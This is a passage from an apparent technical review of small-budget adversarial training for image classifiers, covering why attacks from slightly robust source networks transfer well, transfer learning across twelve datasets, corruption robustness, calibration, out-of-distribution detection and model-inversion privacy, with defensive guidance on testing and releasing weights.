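These numbers can be compared only within a row, because some networks give any two photographs fairly similar representations. The standard source's value of 0.529 on CLIP therefore does not mean that its attack transferred well, and the attack almost never made CLIP predict the target label. For Xception, two unrelated photographs probably have a similarity no higher than 0.404, the lowest value in its row, because the perturbation is meant to make the images' representations more similar. On that assumption, the standard source raised the similarity by at least 0.06 and the source trained at 0.1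 raised it by at least 0.19. Measuring unperturbed pairs would have shown the actual baseline.

Plots of the representations agree with the averages. Images perturbed using slightly robust source networks formed tight clusters around their targets in the destination network, but those perturbed using a standard source mostly did not. The successful attacks from standard sources therefore probably depend on a few sensitive features.

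The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where the similarity peaked at source budgets of about 0.03 to 0.05. On Xception, it rose from 0.609 with a standard source to 0.667 at a budget of 0.05, then fell to 0.494 at a budget of 1. The largest gain on any CIFAR-10 destination was about 0.11, compared with 0.23 on ImageNet. This may be because most CIFAR-10 destinations already scored above 0.6 with a standard source, which left less room to improve.

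### The shared-features account

Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every network they tested, whereas two standard networks may share few features. They developed this idea earlier in 2021 in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, which divides the patterns a network can use into three types. Some are large and robust, such as the shape of a dog. Others are small and fragile but belong to a robust pattern, such as the texture of the dog's nose. The rest are fragile quirks of the dataset that are unrelated to the dog.

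Many small patterns could identify a dog equally well, so two standard networks may rely on different ones. An attack on the first then changes patterns that the second does not use. A slightly robust source cannot rely on the most fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to change more of the dog's features, which are likely to include those the destination uses. A source trained against large perturbations ignores many of the fragile patterns that standard networks rely on, so an attack on it leaves those patterns unchanged. That would explain why success against standard networks falls again as the training perturbations grow, while success against fully robust networks, which ignore the same patterns, does not.

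In the earlier paper, Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are linked. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to train a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed, relabelled images in which only non-robust features predicted the labels. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features of a robust network. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have scored 10%, the chance level. It scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from robust networks with budgets from 1/16 to 1.

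However, some robust information might have leaked into the relabelled training set. To control for this, the researchers chose the new labels so that robust features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy on the same rebuilt CIFAR-10 images was then only 11% to 14%, where chance is 10%. This control is strict, because any robust feature the network learned would lower its accuracy, but the remaining effect is small. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where accuracy in the control was 22% to 24% and chance is 11%.

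Another experiment in the paper is closer to attack transfer. Test images were rebuilt from one network's features, then classified by a standard ResNet-50. It classified 58.3% correctly when the features came from another standard network, 79.9% when they came from a network trained with a budget of 1/16, and 56.3% at a budget of 1. Accuracy peaked at 1/32. But the rebuilding starts from an unrelated photograph, and a standard network's representation is so easy to change that the result still looks much like that photograph. The 58.3% score may therefore be low partly because the image changed so little, and not only because the networks lack shared features.

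*Uncovering Universal Features* (2021), a workshop paper by the same group, suggests that studying one slightly robust network could give insight into every standard network trained on the same data. That claim is stronger than the measurements support. In the representation test, the similarity never exceeded 0.24 on EfficientNet-B4 or 0.21 on ViT, so these networks may compute much that differs from what the source network computes.

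### Similarity between architectures

If robust training pushes networks towards the same features, robust networks with different architectures should resemble one another. Jones, Springer and colleagues tested this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022). Researchers usually compare two networks' activations on the same photographs, but this can overstate the similarity. For example, one network may recognise cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats contain both, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together even though they depend on different features.

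Jones explains the solution in a blog post, *a better index of similarity*. The researchers start from a photograph of another class, such as a toucan, and change it until one network gives it the same representation as a photograph of a cat. If that network recognizes cats only by their tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a network that recognizes cats by their ears will not respond to it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity across nine ImageNet architectures was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on the altered ones.

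With this measure, Jones and colleagues found that similarity between architectures increased with robustness. They also found that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with standard ones, which they interpret as a sign that the two kinds of network have entangled representations. This supports the shared-features account and helps explain why attacks can transfer better from a robust network to a standard one than between two standard networks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks ignored many of the same changes to an image.

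A later retest, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), gave less favourable results. It used four measures of similarity to compare networks trained at the same ℓ2 budget, up to 3 on ImageNet. On altered images, similarity rose with the budget on every dataset. On ordinary images, it rose on ImageNet but showed no consistent trend on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

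On ordinary images, the networks agreed less often as the training budget rose. Lower accuracy may account for part of the fall, because networks that make more mistakes can be wrong in different ways. But the most robust networks differed little in accuracy, which would have allowed them to agree far more often than they did. The disagreement seems to arise in the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues kept each robust network's representation and trained a new last layer on it, most pairs agreed more often than standard networks do, although the retrained networks lost some accuracy and robustness.

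These results limit the claim that robust networks are all alike, but they do not contradict the transfer experiments. Two networks can respond to the same patterns and still weigh them differently when a photograph is ambiguous. A targeted attack changes those patterns so strongly that the difference in weighting may not matter. Also, Klabunde and colleagues always compared networks that had the same budget, while most of the attacks above went from a slightly robust source to a standard destination.

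### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two properties of the source, without referring to features. The first is the smoothness of its loss, or how little the input gradient changes as the image changes, and they measure it by the loss's curvature. The second is its gradient similarity to a destination, which is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' input gradients at the same clean image.

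For a short step along the source's gradient, the destination's loss rises in proportion to the cosine between the two networks' gradients. This cosine averaged 0.141 between a standard ResNet-18 and a standard VGG16 on CIFAR-10. To first order, a step along the source's gradient therefore has to be about seven times as long as a step along the destination's own gradient to raise the destination's loss by the same amount. Transferred attacks thus need fairly large perturbations, and over such distances the source's smoothness matters. If the source's gradient turns sharply within a short distance, the attack follows changes in direction that are specific to the source. A smooth source gives the attack a steadier direction, so whatever agreement the two gradients had at the clean image lasts over a longer distance.

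In their measurements, curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to other networks fell gradually throughout. Training with a small budget therefore makes a network much smoother with little loss of similarity, and attacks on it succeed more often against other networks. Larger budgets add little smoothness but keep reducing similarity, so the success rate drops.

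They suggest that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training changes the distribution of training images. Many perturbed images lie off the data manifold, so the source learns from images unlike those the destination learned from. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways, including Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels. Heavy use of Mixup on CIFAR-10 raised the source's clean accuracy from 94.4% to 96.1% but reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 31.3%, at an attack budget of 8/255. Gradient similarity also fell.

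Smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success across sources trained in many different ways, depending on the destination and the attack budget. Clean accuracy was almost unrelated to success. On CIFAR-10, gradient similarity mattered most for small attacks and smoothness became more important for large ones, as expected from the argument above. These are correlations, and most changes to the training altered both properties at once.

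Zhang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the chance of transfer. The bound rises with smoothness and gradient similarity, but it subtracts a term proportional to √(2 − 2s), where s is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. Even if s were as high as the average similarity, 0.141, the square root would be 1.31, which would probably make the bound negative. The theorem therefore supports the claim that smoothness and gradient similarity increase transfer, but it doesn't establish by how much.

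### Other ways to get a smooth source

If smoothness is what matters, adversarial training should not be the only way to make attacks transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried penalties on the input gradient and on the Jacobian, as well as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. SAM never perturbs the images. With ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget of 4/255, the untargeted success rates were:

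| Source training | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3% | 42.3% | 53.6% | 70.7% |
| Small-budget adversarial | 59.0% | 50.3% | 53.3% | 65.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 62.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 64.3% | 74.5% | 88.5% |

Small-budget training made no difference to attack success on Inception-v3 and reduced it on DenseNet-121. SAM and the Jacobian penalty did much better on all four destination networks. At an attack budget of 16/255, small-budget training helped on every destination network except DenseNet-121, where it made no difference and attacks from the standard source already succeeded 98.6% of the time.

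The ranking is different on ImageNette. With ResNet-50 sources and a limit of 16/255, targeted attacks from the small-budget source succeeded on 84.7% to 94.1% of images, depending on the destination. SAM did worse on all four destinations, with 52.4% on MobileNet-v2 and 53.7% on Xception, and the input-gradient penalty did about as well as small-budget training. So small-budget training is one of several ways to produce a source whose attacks transfer, and the best one depends on the images and the size of the attack.

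### Whether the two accounts conflict

The accounts seem to conflict at small training budgets. Zhang and colleagues found that a slightly robust network's gradients resemble those of standard networks slightly less, though one might expect them to be more similar if the network shares more features with standard networks.

But the two groups measured different things. Gradient similarity compares how two networks respond to a tiny change in a clean image, where the most fragile patterns dominate a standard network's gradient. A slightly robust network is less sensitive to some of those patterns, so its gradient can differ even if the two networks share most of their larger patterns. The representation test uses perturbations of up to 16/255, which are big enough to change the larger patterns too.

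The representation test can't settle whether slightly robust networks share more features with other networks, because the test is itself a transferred attack. A smoother source network would make that attack transfer better for the reasons Zhang and colleagues give, whether or not they do. Slight robustness may make shared features easier to reach without adding any.

Two results suggest that shared features are only part of the explanation. When Springer and colleagues changed the loss function, the best source budget moved from 0.1 to 1 for most destinations, although the networks and their features stayed the same. SAM also improved transfer without any training on perturbed images. However, SAM may also lead networks to common features, since it raised their gradient similarity to other networks. Smoothness and gradient similarity also don't explain why two networks' gradients agree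 at all, and shared features are the natural explanation for that.

A better test would compare sources with the same curvature, one trained with a small adversarial budget and the other with a gradient penalty. If the adversarially trained source still did better on the representation test, adversarial training would be adding something besides smoothness. Researchers could also repeat the test at several perturbation sizes. The best source budget should rise with perturbation size if smoothness is the main cause, but stay roughly the same if the best budget depends only on which features the networks share.

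### Other sources and newer destinations

On ImageNet, Springer and colleagues used only ResNet-50 as a source, and the sources that Zhang and colleagues trained themselves were also ResNets, so both accounts rest mainly on one family of networks. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) used attack transfer to compare 69 ImageNet networks and found that changing the architecture affected the results more than changing the initial weights, learning rate or weight decay. The best source budget could therefore be quite different for a transformer.

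Zhang and colleagues tested transformer sources, but trained them with SAM instead of small-budget adversarial training. Adversarial images made on a SAM-trained ViT fooled six convolutional networks 11 to 32 percentage points more often than those made on an ordinary ViT. However, the ordinary ViT had also had extra pretraining and heavy data augmentation, which may have made its attacks transfer less well, so the difference may not be due to SAM alone.

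They also sent their ImageNette images to three commercial image-recognition services. With a limit of 16/255, the untargeted success rates were:

| Service | Standard source | Source trained at ℓ2 1 | Source trained at ℓ2 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Rekognition | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The rise and fall thus also appears on systems whose architecture and training data the researchers did not know. An earlier study of commercial services by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer. A comparison that combines small and large budgets could easily miss an effect that rises and then falls. At 8/255 the benefit disappeared on AWS, with success rates of 9.4% for the standard source and 9.6% for the slightly robust one.

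The services have probably changed their models since 2023, and the other target networks are older still. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) confirmed that small budgets work best for ResNet-50 sources trained under the ℓ∞ norm, but evidence on the large multimodal models of 2026 is lacking. Of the networks attacked in the experiments above, CLIP is the most similar to those models. Slightly robust sources made attacks on CLIP much more successful, but even with the best source in the table, attacks failed on almost three quarters of the images.

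### What defenders can do

Keeping a classifier's weights secret protects it less than tests with standard source networks suggest. Adversarial images made with a standard ResNet-50 have a targeted success rate of 0.4% against CLIP, but the rate is 26.7% when the source network was trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 1. Tests of transferred attacks should therefore include slightly robust sources, and ideally also sources trained with SAM or a gradient penalty.

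Combining several standard networks may also be a weaker defense than it seems. Networks that rely on different features make different mistakes, so an attack on one often fails on the others. But attacks created using a slightly robust network succeeded at high rates on each of several quite different convolutional networks. A developer would need to know how often one image fooled all of them at once, which Springer and colleagues did not report.

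Adversarially training the destination network helps protect it, but how much depends on the source network the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG16 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. Untargeted adversarial images from a standard source fooled the 0.01 network 51.3% of the time and the 0.05 network 22.5% of the time. When the source had the same kind of adversarial training as the destination, the rates rose to 77.0% and 69.6%. Slight robustness therefore protects against attackers who use ordinary networks, but most of this protection disappears if the attacker uses a similar slightly robust network. Full robustness is safer for a system that has to withstand deliberate attacks, but fully robust networks should also be tested with robust sources.

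Perturbations of 16/255 are also twice as large as those that people usually recognised in Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs. Human reviewers can therefore catch many of these attacks, but a fully automatic system has no such protection.

### Releasing slightly robust weights

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use their findings against existing systems. If someone publishes the weights of a slightly robust network, an attacker doesn't have to train one. The extra risk depends on which networks are already public. The ImageNet ResNets from Salman and colleagues have been public since 2020, so another slightly robust ResNet-50 trained on the same images adds little risk. A slightly robust version of a newer architecture, or one trained on the same private data as a deployed system, could add much more, because nobody knows how well attacks from it would transfer.

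Withholding only the slightly robust networks would not remove the risk, since SAM and gradient penalties can produce source networks that are as good or better. It would also make defensive research harder. The ImageNet experiments were possible only because the weights were public, and defenders need the same networks to test their own systems.

Before releasing a new slightly robust network, a developer can measure how often attacks made on it fool a range of standard and robust classifiers, and compare the results with those for the public ResNet-50s. If the new network's attacks transfer no better, publishing it gives attackers little they don't already have. If they transfer much better, the developer can warn the operators of similar systems first or limit access to researchers. A company that uses the network in its own product has a more direct reason for caution, because once the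 weights are public, an attacker can compute perturbations on the product's own network instead of relying on transfer.

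## Choosing the budget for a given use

The best training budget depends on the task. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3 is a better fixed starting point for classifying CIFAR-10 images than every version trained with a smaller budget, but it is worse than all of them for telling bird species apart. Developers therefore have to compare several budgets on their own task.

### The selection procedure

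1. Choose a measure of success and set aside two groups of labelled images, one for choosing the budget and one for the final test.
2. Download or train networks at several budgets, including ε = 0. On ImageNet, ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 make a reasonable first grid.
3. Adapt each network to the task several times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights of any new layer and the order of the training images. Average the scores.
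4. Pick the budget with the highest average, and try its neighbours if the grid was coarse.
5. Run that budget and ε = 0 again with new seeds, and report only these results, measured on the second group of images.

The new seeds matter because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If ten networks are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 0.77 points too high on average. Salman and colleagues avoided this bias by using one set of seeds to find the best budget and another to measure its performance. New seeds can't correct for luck in the original ImageNet training, though, because there is only one public network for each architecture and budget.

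They averaged over ten runs and compared the robust and standard networks with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average score, s is the standard deviation between runs, and n is the number of runs. With ten runs in each group and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, a difference of 0.5 points gives t = 3.7. Anything above about 2.1 is significant at the 5% level, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

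If several budgets are tied, a second requirement, such as clean accuracy or robustness, can decide.

### Transfer learning on twelve datasets

Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one dataset for another task. In the cheaper version, the developer freezes the ImageNet network, replaces its last layer and trains only the new layer, so success depends on the representation the network already has. In the more expensive version, called full-network fine-tuning, all the weights change. Salman and colleagues tried both on twelve sets of images. With a frozen ResNet-50, accuracy in percent was:

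| Dataset | ε = 0 | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ2 3 | Best budget | Best budget at low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 3 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 1 | 3 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 1 | 3 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.35 | 49.19 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 0.1 | 1 |
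| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.21 | 82.10 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 0.03 | 1 |
| DTD (textures) | 68.14 | 68.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 0.01 | 5 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 54.69 | 53.45 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 0 | 3 |

The reported best budget for CIFAR-100 is 1. This matches the results for full-network fine-tuning, where a budget of 1 beat 3 in three of the four main architectures. With frozen weights, however, 3 was best in all four.

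Several of the budgets that score best in the table probably do so by chance. On SUN397, a budget of 0.01 beats standard training by only 0.13 points. The paper reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 79.61% and 78.16% for a frozen standard ResNet-50 in two separate experiments, so differences of a point or less between single entries mean little. The large gains on the two CIFAR datasets and the large losses at a budget of 3 on most of the others are much more reliable.

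The paper's main comparison uses the best architecture and budget for each dataset. With frozen weights, the robust network was ahead on all twelve datasets, by 21 points on CIFAR-100 but by less than a quarter of a point on DTD, Flowers and Pets. Part of the advantage on other datasets may have nothing to do with robustness. When ResNet-50's layers were made four times as wide, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.81% at ε = 0 to 89.90% at ε = 0.01, and accuracy on Food rose from 65.04% to 69.26%. The double-width version got slightly worse on both. A budget of 0.01 allows almost no change to an image, so some other difference between the two quadruple-width networks seems a likelier cause of the gains. The best robust results on Food, SUN397 and Caltech-256 come from the quadruple-width network at budgets of 0.01 or 0.03. With the ordinary ResNet-50, the gains on these datasets are below half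 a point.

Fine-tuning the whole network makes the budget less important. On Birdsnap, raising ε from 0 to 3 lowers the accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 73.38% to 71.71%, compared with a fall of 11 points when the weights are frozen. With the best architecture and budget for each dataset, fine-tuned robust networks scored 0.5 to 3 points higher than standard ones on eight datasets and were within 0.2 points of them on the other four.

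With a frozen ResNet-50 trained under the ℓ∞ norm, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.16% at ε = 0, 90.55% at ε = 0.5/255 and 93.68% at ε = 8/255. The smallest non-zero budget therefore brought about four fifths of the gain. But 0.5/255 is not especially small relative to the ℓ2 grid, because a similar accuracy under the ℓ2 norm requires a budget between 0.25 and 0.5. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 brought less than two fifths of the gain available under that norm.

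The robust DenseNet-161 is available only at ℓ2 3. After fine-tuning, it beat the standard version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but did worse on the other five datasets. Someone working with detailed photographs may therefore do better with a slightly robust ResNet-50 or a standard DenseNet than with a fully robust DenseNet. Among the six architectures released only at ℓ2 0 and 3, ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in the robust versions' CIFAR-10 accuracy. So once the budget is fixed, the network with higher ImageNet accuracy is usually the better starting point. Extra width also helped robust networks more consistently than standard ones.

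The benefit extends to object detection, where the network draws a box around each object. Salman and colleagues built detectors from a standard ResNet-50 and from robust ones, including twelve robust versions on PASCAL VOC, a common detection dataset. The best robust network beat their standard one on every task. On COCO, a larger dataset, an older standard ResNet-50 with a slightly different design still beat the best robust network by 0.07 points in object detection.

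Other studies disagree about whether adversarially trained networks transfer better than standard ones. Utrera and colleagues independently found in 2020 that they do. According to Salman and colleagues, an earlier study by Shafahi and colleagues found that standard networks gave better clean accuracy on the new task, but its aim was to transfer robustness to that task. The disagreement is less surprising given the table above, where whether adversarial training helps or hurts transfer depends on both the dataset and the budget.

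### Why the best budget varies

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on granularity, meaning how fine the details that separate the classes are. Their example is a dataset in which one pixel equals δ in one class and 0 in the other, and all other pixels are 0. A standard network's features should separate the classes however small δ is. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes up to size ε, so if δ is smaller than ε, its features may barely differ between the classes. With δ = 0.5, for instance, a network trained at ε = 0.1 should still be useful, but one trained at ε = 1 has learned to ignore changes twice as large as the one that separates the classes.

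Real classes differ in more than one pixel, so the researchers used resolution as a rough stand-in for granularity when they tested shrunken and re-enlarged images. The last column of the table gives the best budgets for ResNet-50 in that test. They moved to between 1 and 5 on all twelve datasets, including Flowers, where standard training had been best. On the shrunken flowers, accuracy was 66.65% at ε = 0 and 78.31% at ε = 3.

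This fits the hypothesis, but it could also be that standard networks rely on fine detail that the shrinking destroys. They would then lose more accuracy than robust networks whatever the distance between the classes. Halving the contrast of the images would be a cleaner test, because it halves the distances between them but keeps the detail. If granularity is what matters, the best budget should fall by about half.

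Under either explanation, a developer working with small or blurred images should include ℓ2 budgets of 1 to 3 in the grid. For sharp images of similar-looking classes, the developer can search mainly between 0 and 0.5 and try 1 as a check.

### New datasets without further training

Transfer learning lets the network adapt to the new images. A harder test is to train on one dataset and classify another with no adaptation. Aggarwal and colleagues trained networks on SVHN's photographs of house numbers and tested them on MNIST's handwritten digits. They also trained networks with Gaussian noise at four strengths.

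| Training budget | Accuracy on SVHN | Accuracy on MNIST | MNIST accuracy with noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.72% | 53.98% | – |
| 1/255 | 95.40% | 75.99% | 74.65% |
| 2/255 | 94.73% | 75.73% | 72.14% |
| 4/255 | 93.31% | 77.26% | 74.30% |
| 8/255 | 90.02% | 69.25% | 58.20% |

Training at 1/255 raised accuracy on MNIST by 22 points without reducing accuracy on SVHN. A budget of 4/255 added another 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, and 8/255 was worse on both datasets. Noise did almost as well as adversarial training at the lowest strength and needs much less computation, so a developer with this kind of problem should try noise first.

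Noise did even better in a second experiment, which trained networks on MNIST and tested them on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The standard network's accuracy was 75.14%. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raised it to 82.41%, and training with noise of the corresponding strength raised it to 81.81%. At 0.3, a common benchmark budget for MNIST, adversarial training gave 73.99%, which is lower than standard training, while training with the strongest noise gave 81.22%.

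The paper gives one figure for each network and doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The jump of more than 20 points on MNIST is too large to dismiss, but digits are simple images, and the result may not hold for photographs.

### Locating objects from image labels

Marking the position of every object in a training set takes a lot of work, so researchers try to locate objects with networks trained only on image labels. The network produces a heat map of the regions that support its answer, and a program draws a box around the strongest region. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

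Aggarwal and colleagues expected that networks with aligned gradients and high clean accuracy would do this well. They tested ResNet-50s on CUB, a set of bird photographs:

| Training budget | Classification accuracy | Correct box, class known | Correct box and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.12% | 60.37% | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% | 61.03% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% | 55.89% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 50.10% |

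The smallest budget did best on both measures of localisation. When the network also had to name the bird, the largest budget gave almost no gain over standard training, because its extra classification errors nearly cancelled the benefit of its better boxes. ADL, a specialised method using a slightly different ResNet-50, got both box and class right 62.29% of the time, a little more often than the smallest budget.

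The paper does not state the norm of these budgets. They are probably ℓ2 budgets, because classification accuracy drops by 2.4 points at 0.5 and 5.2 points at 1, close to the 2.6 and 5.4 points that ResNet-50 loses on ImageNet at the same ℓ2 budgets. The paper tested no budget below 0.5, so the true optimum could be smaller.

### Common corruptions

Blur, sensor noise, poor contrast and JPEG compression can reduce a classifier's accuracy without any attacker. These common corruptions are usually much larger than the perturbations in adversarial training, but a network that depends less on fragile patterns might classify the corrupted images more accurately.

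*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tested this on five medical datasets with images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers trained networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, on clean images and on images with artificial corruptions. The corruptions did most harm to the standard networks on two of the datasets, PathMNIST (tissue under a microscope) and OctMNIST (scans of the retina):

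| Dataset | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Standard, corrupted | Robust, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The better choice depends on the share of corrupted images the system will receive. On these figures, the robust network has higher overall accuracy if more than about 37% of the images are corrupted in PathMNIST, or about 24% in OctMNIST. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the robust network was less accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

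The study's budget is half that of the CIFAR-10 benchmark, and none of its networks had a smaller one. A budget of 1/255 might preserve more accuracy on clean images, but it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain. The standard networks also weren't trained on corrupted images, and the researchers say such training could narrow the gap. Other methods address corruptions directly. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) cites one by Schneider and colleagues that adapts a network to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of its inputs. A developer who expects corruptions should include such methods in the comparison.

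### Unfamiliar images and calibration

A classifier trained on ImageNet gives one of its 1,000 labels to any image, even a medical scan. An out-of-distribution detector tries to flag images that belong to none of the classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Fifteen of the networks came from the ImageNet grid released by Salman and colleagues, so the results show the effect of the budget.

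They measured detection with the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random ImageNet image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50%. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is right on 75% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence, the gap for that group is 5 percentage points.

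| Training budget | Average AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.90% | 3.50 |
| ℓ2 0.05 | 88.86% | 2.68 |
| ℓ2 0.1 | 88.53% | 2.21 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 87.50% | 1.58 |
| ℓ2 1 | 85.99% | 3.35 |
| ℓ2 3 | 79.85% | 9.06 |
| ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 87.25% | 1.23 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 80.26% | 8.92 |

Slight robustness did not improve detection, but it did little harm up to an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Full robustness made detection much worse. Calibration error, by contrast, more than halved at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and then rose well above its starting point. With only one network per budget, the exact position of the minimum is uncertain, but the steady fall in error over six consecutive ℓ2 budgets is hard to explain by chance.

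Better calibration alone probably does not justify adversarial training, because a developer can usually get it more easily with temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant chosen on held-out images. The improved calibration is a useful extra for someone who already wants a slightly robust network.

The averages also hide large differences between detectors. In the analysis by Krumpl and colleagues, the combination of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either the network or the detector alone. For networks trained in unusual ways, they recommend detectors based on distances between features or on feature statistics, such as one that compares an image's representation with its nearest neighbours in the training set. The developer should therefore choose the budget first, then compare detectors on the network trained with it.

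### Privacy of the training images

A model inversion attack uses a network's weights to reconstruct what its training images looked like. Torp and colleagues ran such attacks on face recognition networks and counted how often a separate network recognised the person in the reconstruction. The rate was 88.2% for an undefended ResNet-152. A defence called TL-DMI reduced it to 19.0%, but accuracy under adversarial perturbations of 0.0005 (about an eighth of a grey level) fell from 89.9% to zero.

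They found the same pattern across 18 networks, some undefended and some with defences meant to limit the information a network holds about its training images. Robust accuracy at three tiny attack budgets, together with clean accuracy, explained about 93% of the variation in the success of one attack. They then tested the link by experiment with anti-adversarial training, which minimises

L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ, y′)

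Here δ is a small perturbation that pushes the image towards a wrong class y′, and the network learns to classify the perturbed image as y′. This rewards reliance on non-robust features. In a test of ten networks, the inversion attack had a success rate of 84% on the five ordinary networks and 6.5% on the five trained this way.

Adversarial training does the opposite, so it could make inversion easier even at a small budget. One of the attack budgets in the regression was 0.0025, or about 0.6/255, which is close to the smallest ℓ∞ training budget on ImageNet. But the regression can't predict the size of the effect, because none of the 18 networks had more than 20% accuracy at that attack budget, and a slightly robust network could have far more. If its accuracy were 50 points higher, the linear model would predict a rise in leakage of about 115 points, which is impossible.

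Anyone planning to release a slightly robust network trained on private images should first run an inversion attack on it and, for comparison, on a standard network. The privacy risk matters less for networks trained on public photographs.

### Deliberate attackers

A small budget is the wrong choice when attackers can choose the size of their perturbations. Based on the CIFAR-10 figures from Aggarwal and colleagues, the network trained at 8/255 is more accurate overall than the one trained at 1/255 once attackers perturb about 8% of the images at 8/255.

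Average accuracy also understates the risk from someone trying to get a banned image past a filter, who can try many images and needs only one to succeed. Even against the network trained at 8/255, more than half of attempts at that size work, so full robustness should be combined with other defences, such as human review and limits on repeated attempts.

Slight robustness is a reasonable choice when clean accuracy matters most and something else limits the attacker, such as a reviewer who would notice a larger perturbation. The developer should still test the network against attacks made on other slightly robust networks, because those attacks transfer unusually well.

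### Budgets by use

| Use | Budgets tried | Best result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to small images (CIFAR) | ℓ2 0.01 to 5; ℓ∞ 0.5/255 to 8/255 | ℓ2 3 with frozen weights, about 1 to 3 with fine-tuning | Strong: four architectures and repeated runs |
| Transfer to detailed photographs | ℓ2 0.01 to 5 | Mostly ℓ2 0 to 1, often with small gains | Moderate: ten datasets, but many differences are within chance |
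| Digits from a new dataset | ℓ∞ 1/255 to 8/255 on SVHN; 0.05 to 0.3 on MNIST | From 53.98% to 75.99% at 1/255 and 77.26% at 4/255 | Limited: single figures, and noise does nearly as well |
| Locating birds from image labels | 0.5, 1 and 2, probably ℓ2 | From 60.37% to 77.93% at 0.5, class known | Limited: one dataset and single figures |
| Corrupted biomedical images | ℓ∞ 4/255 | From 27.72% to 60.90% on OctMNIST | Moderate at 4/255, none for smaller budgets |
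| Detecting unfamiliar images | ℓ2 0.01 to 5; ℓ∞ 0.5/255 to 8/255 | No gain, and little loss up to ℓ2 0.1 | Moderate: 21 detectors, but one architecture |
| Calibration | ℓ2 0.01 to 5; ℓ∞ 0.5/255 to 8/255 | Error down from 3.50 to 1.23 points at ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | Moderate: consistent trend, one network per budget |
| Privacy of training images | No direct comparison of training budgets | Standard or less robust networks probably leak less | Indirect: experiments on less robust networks |
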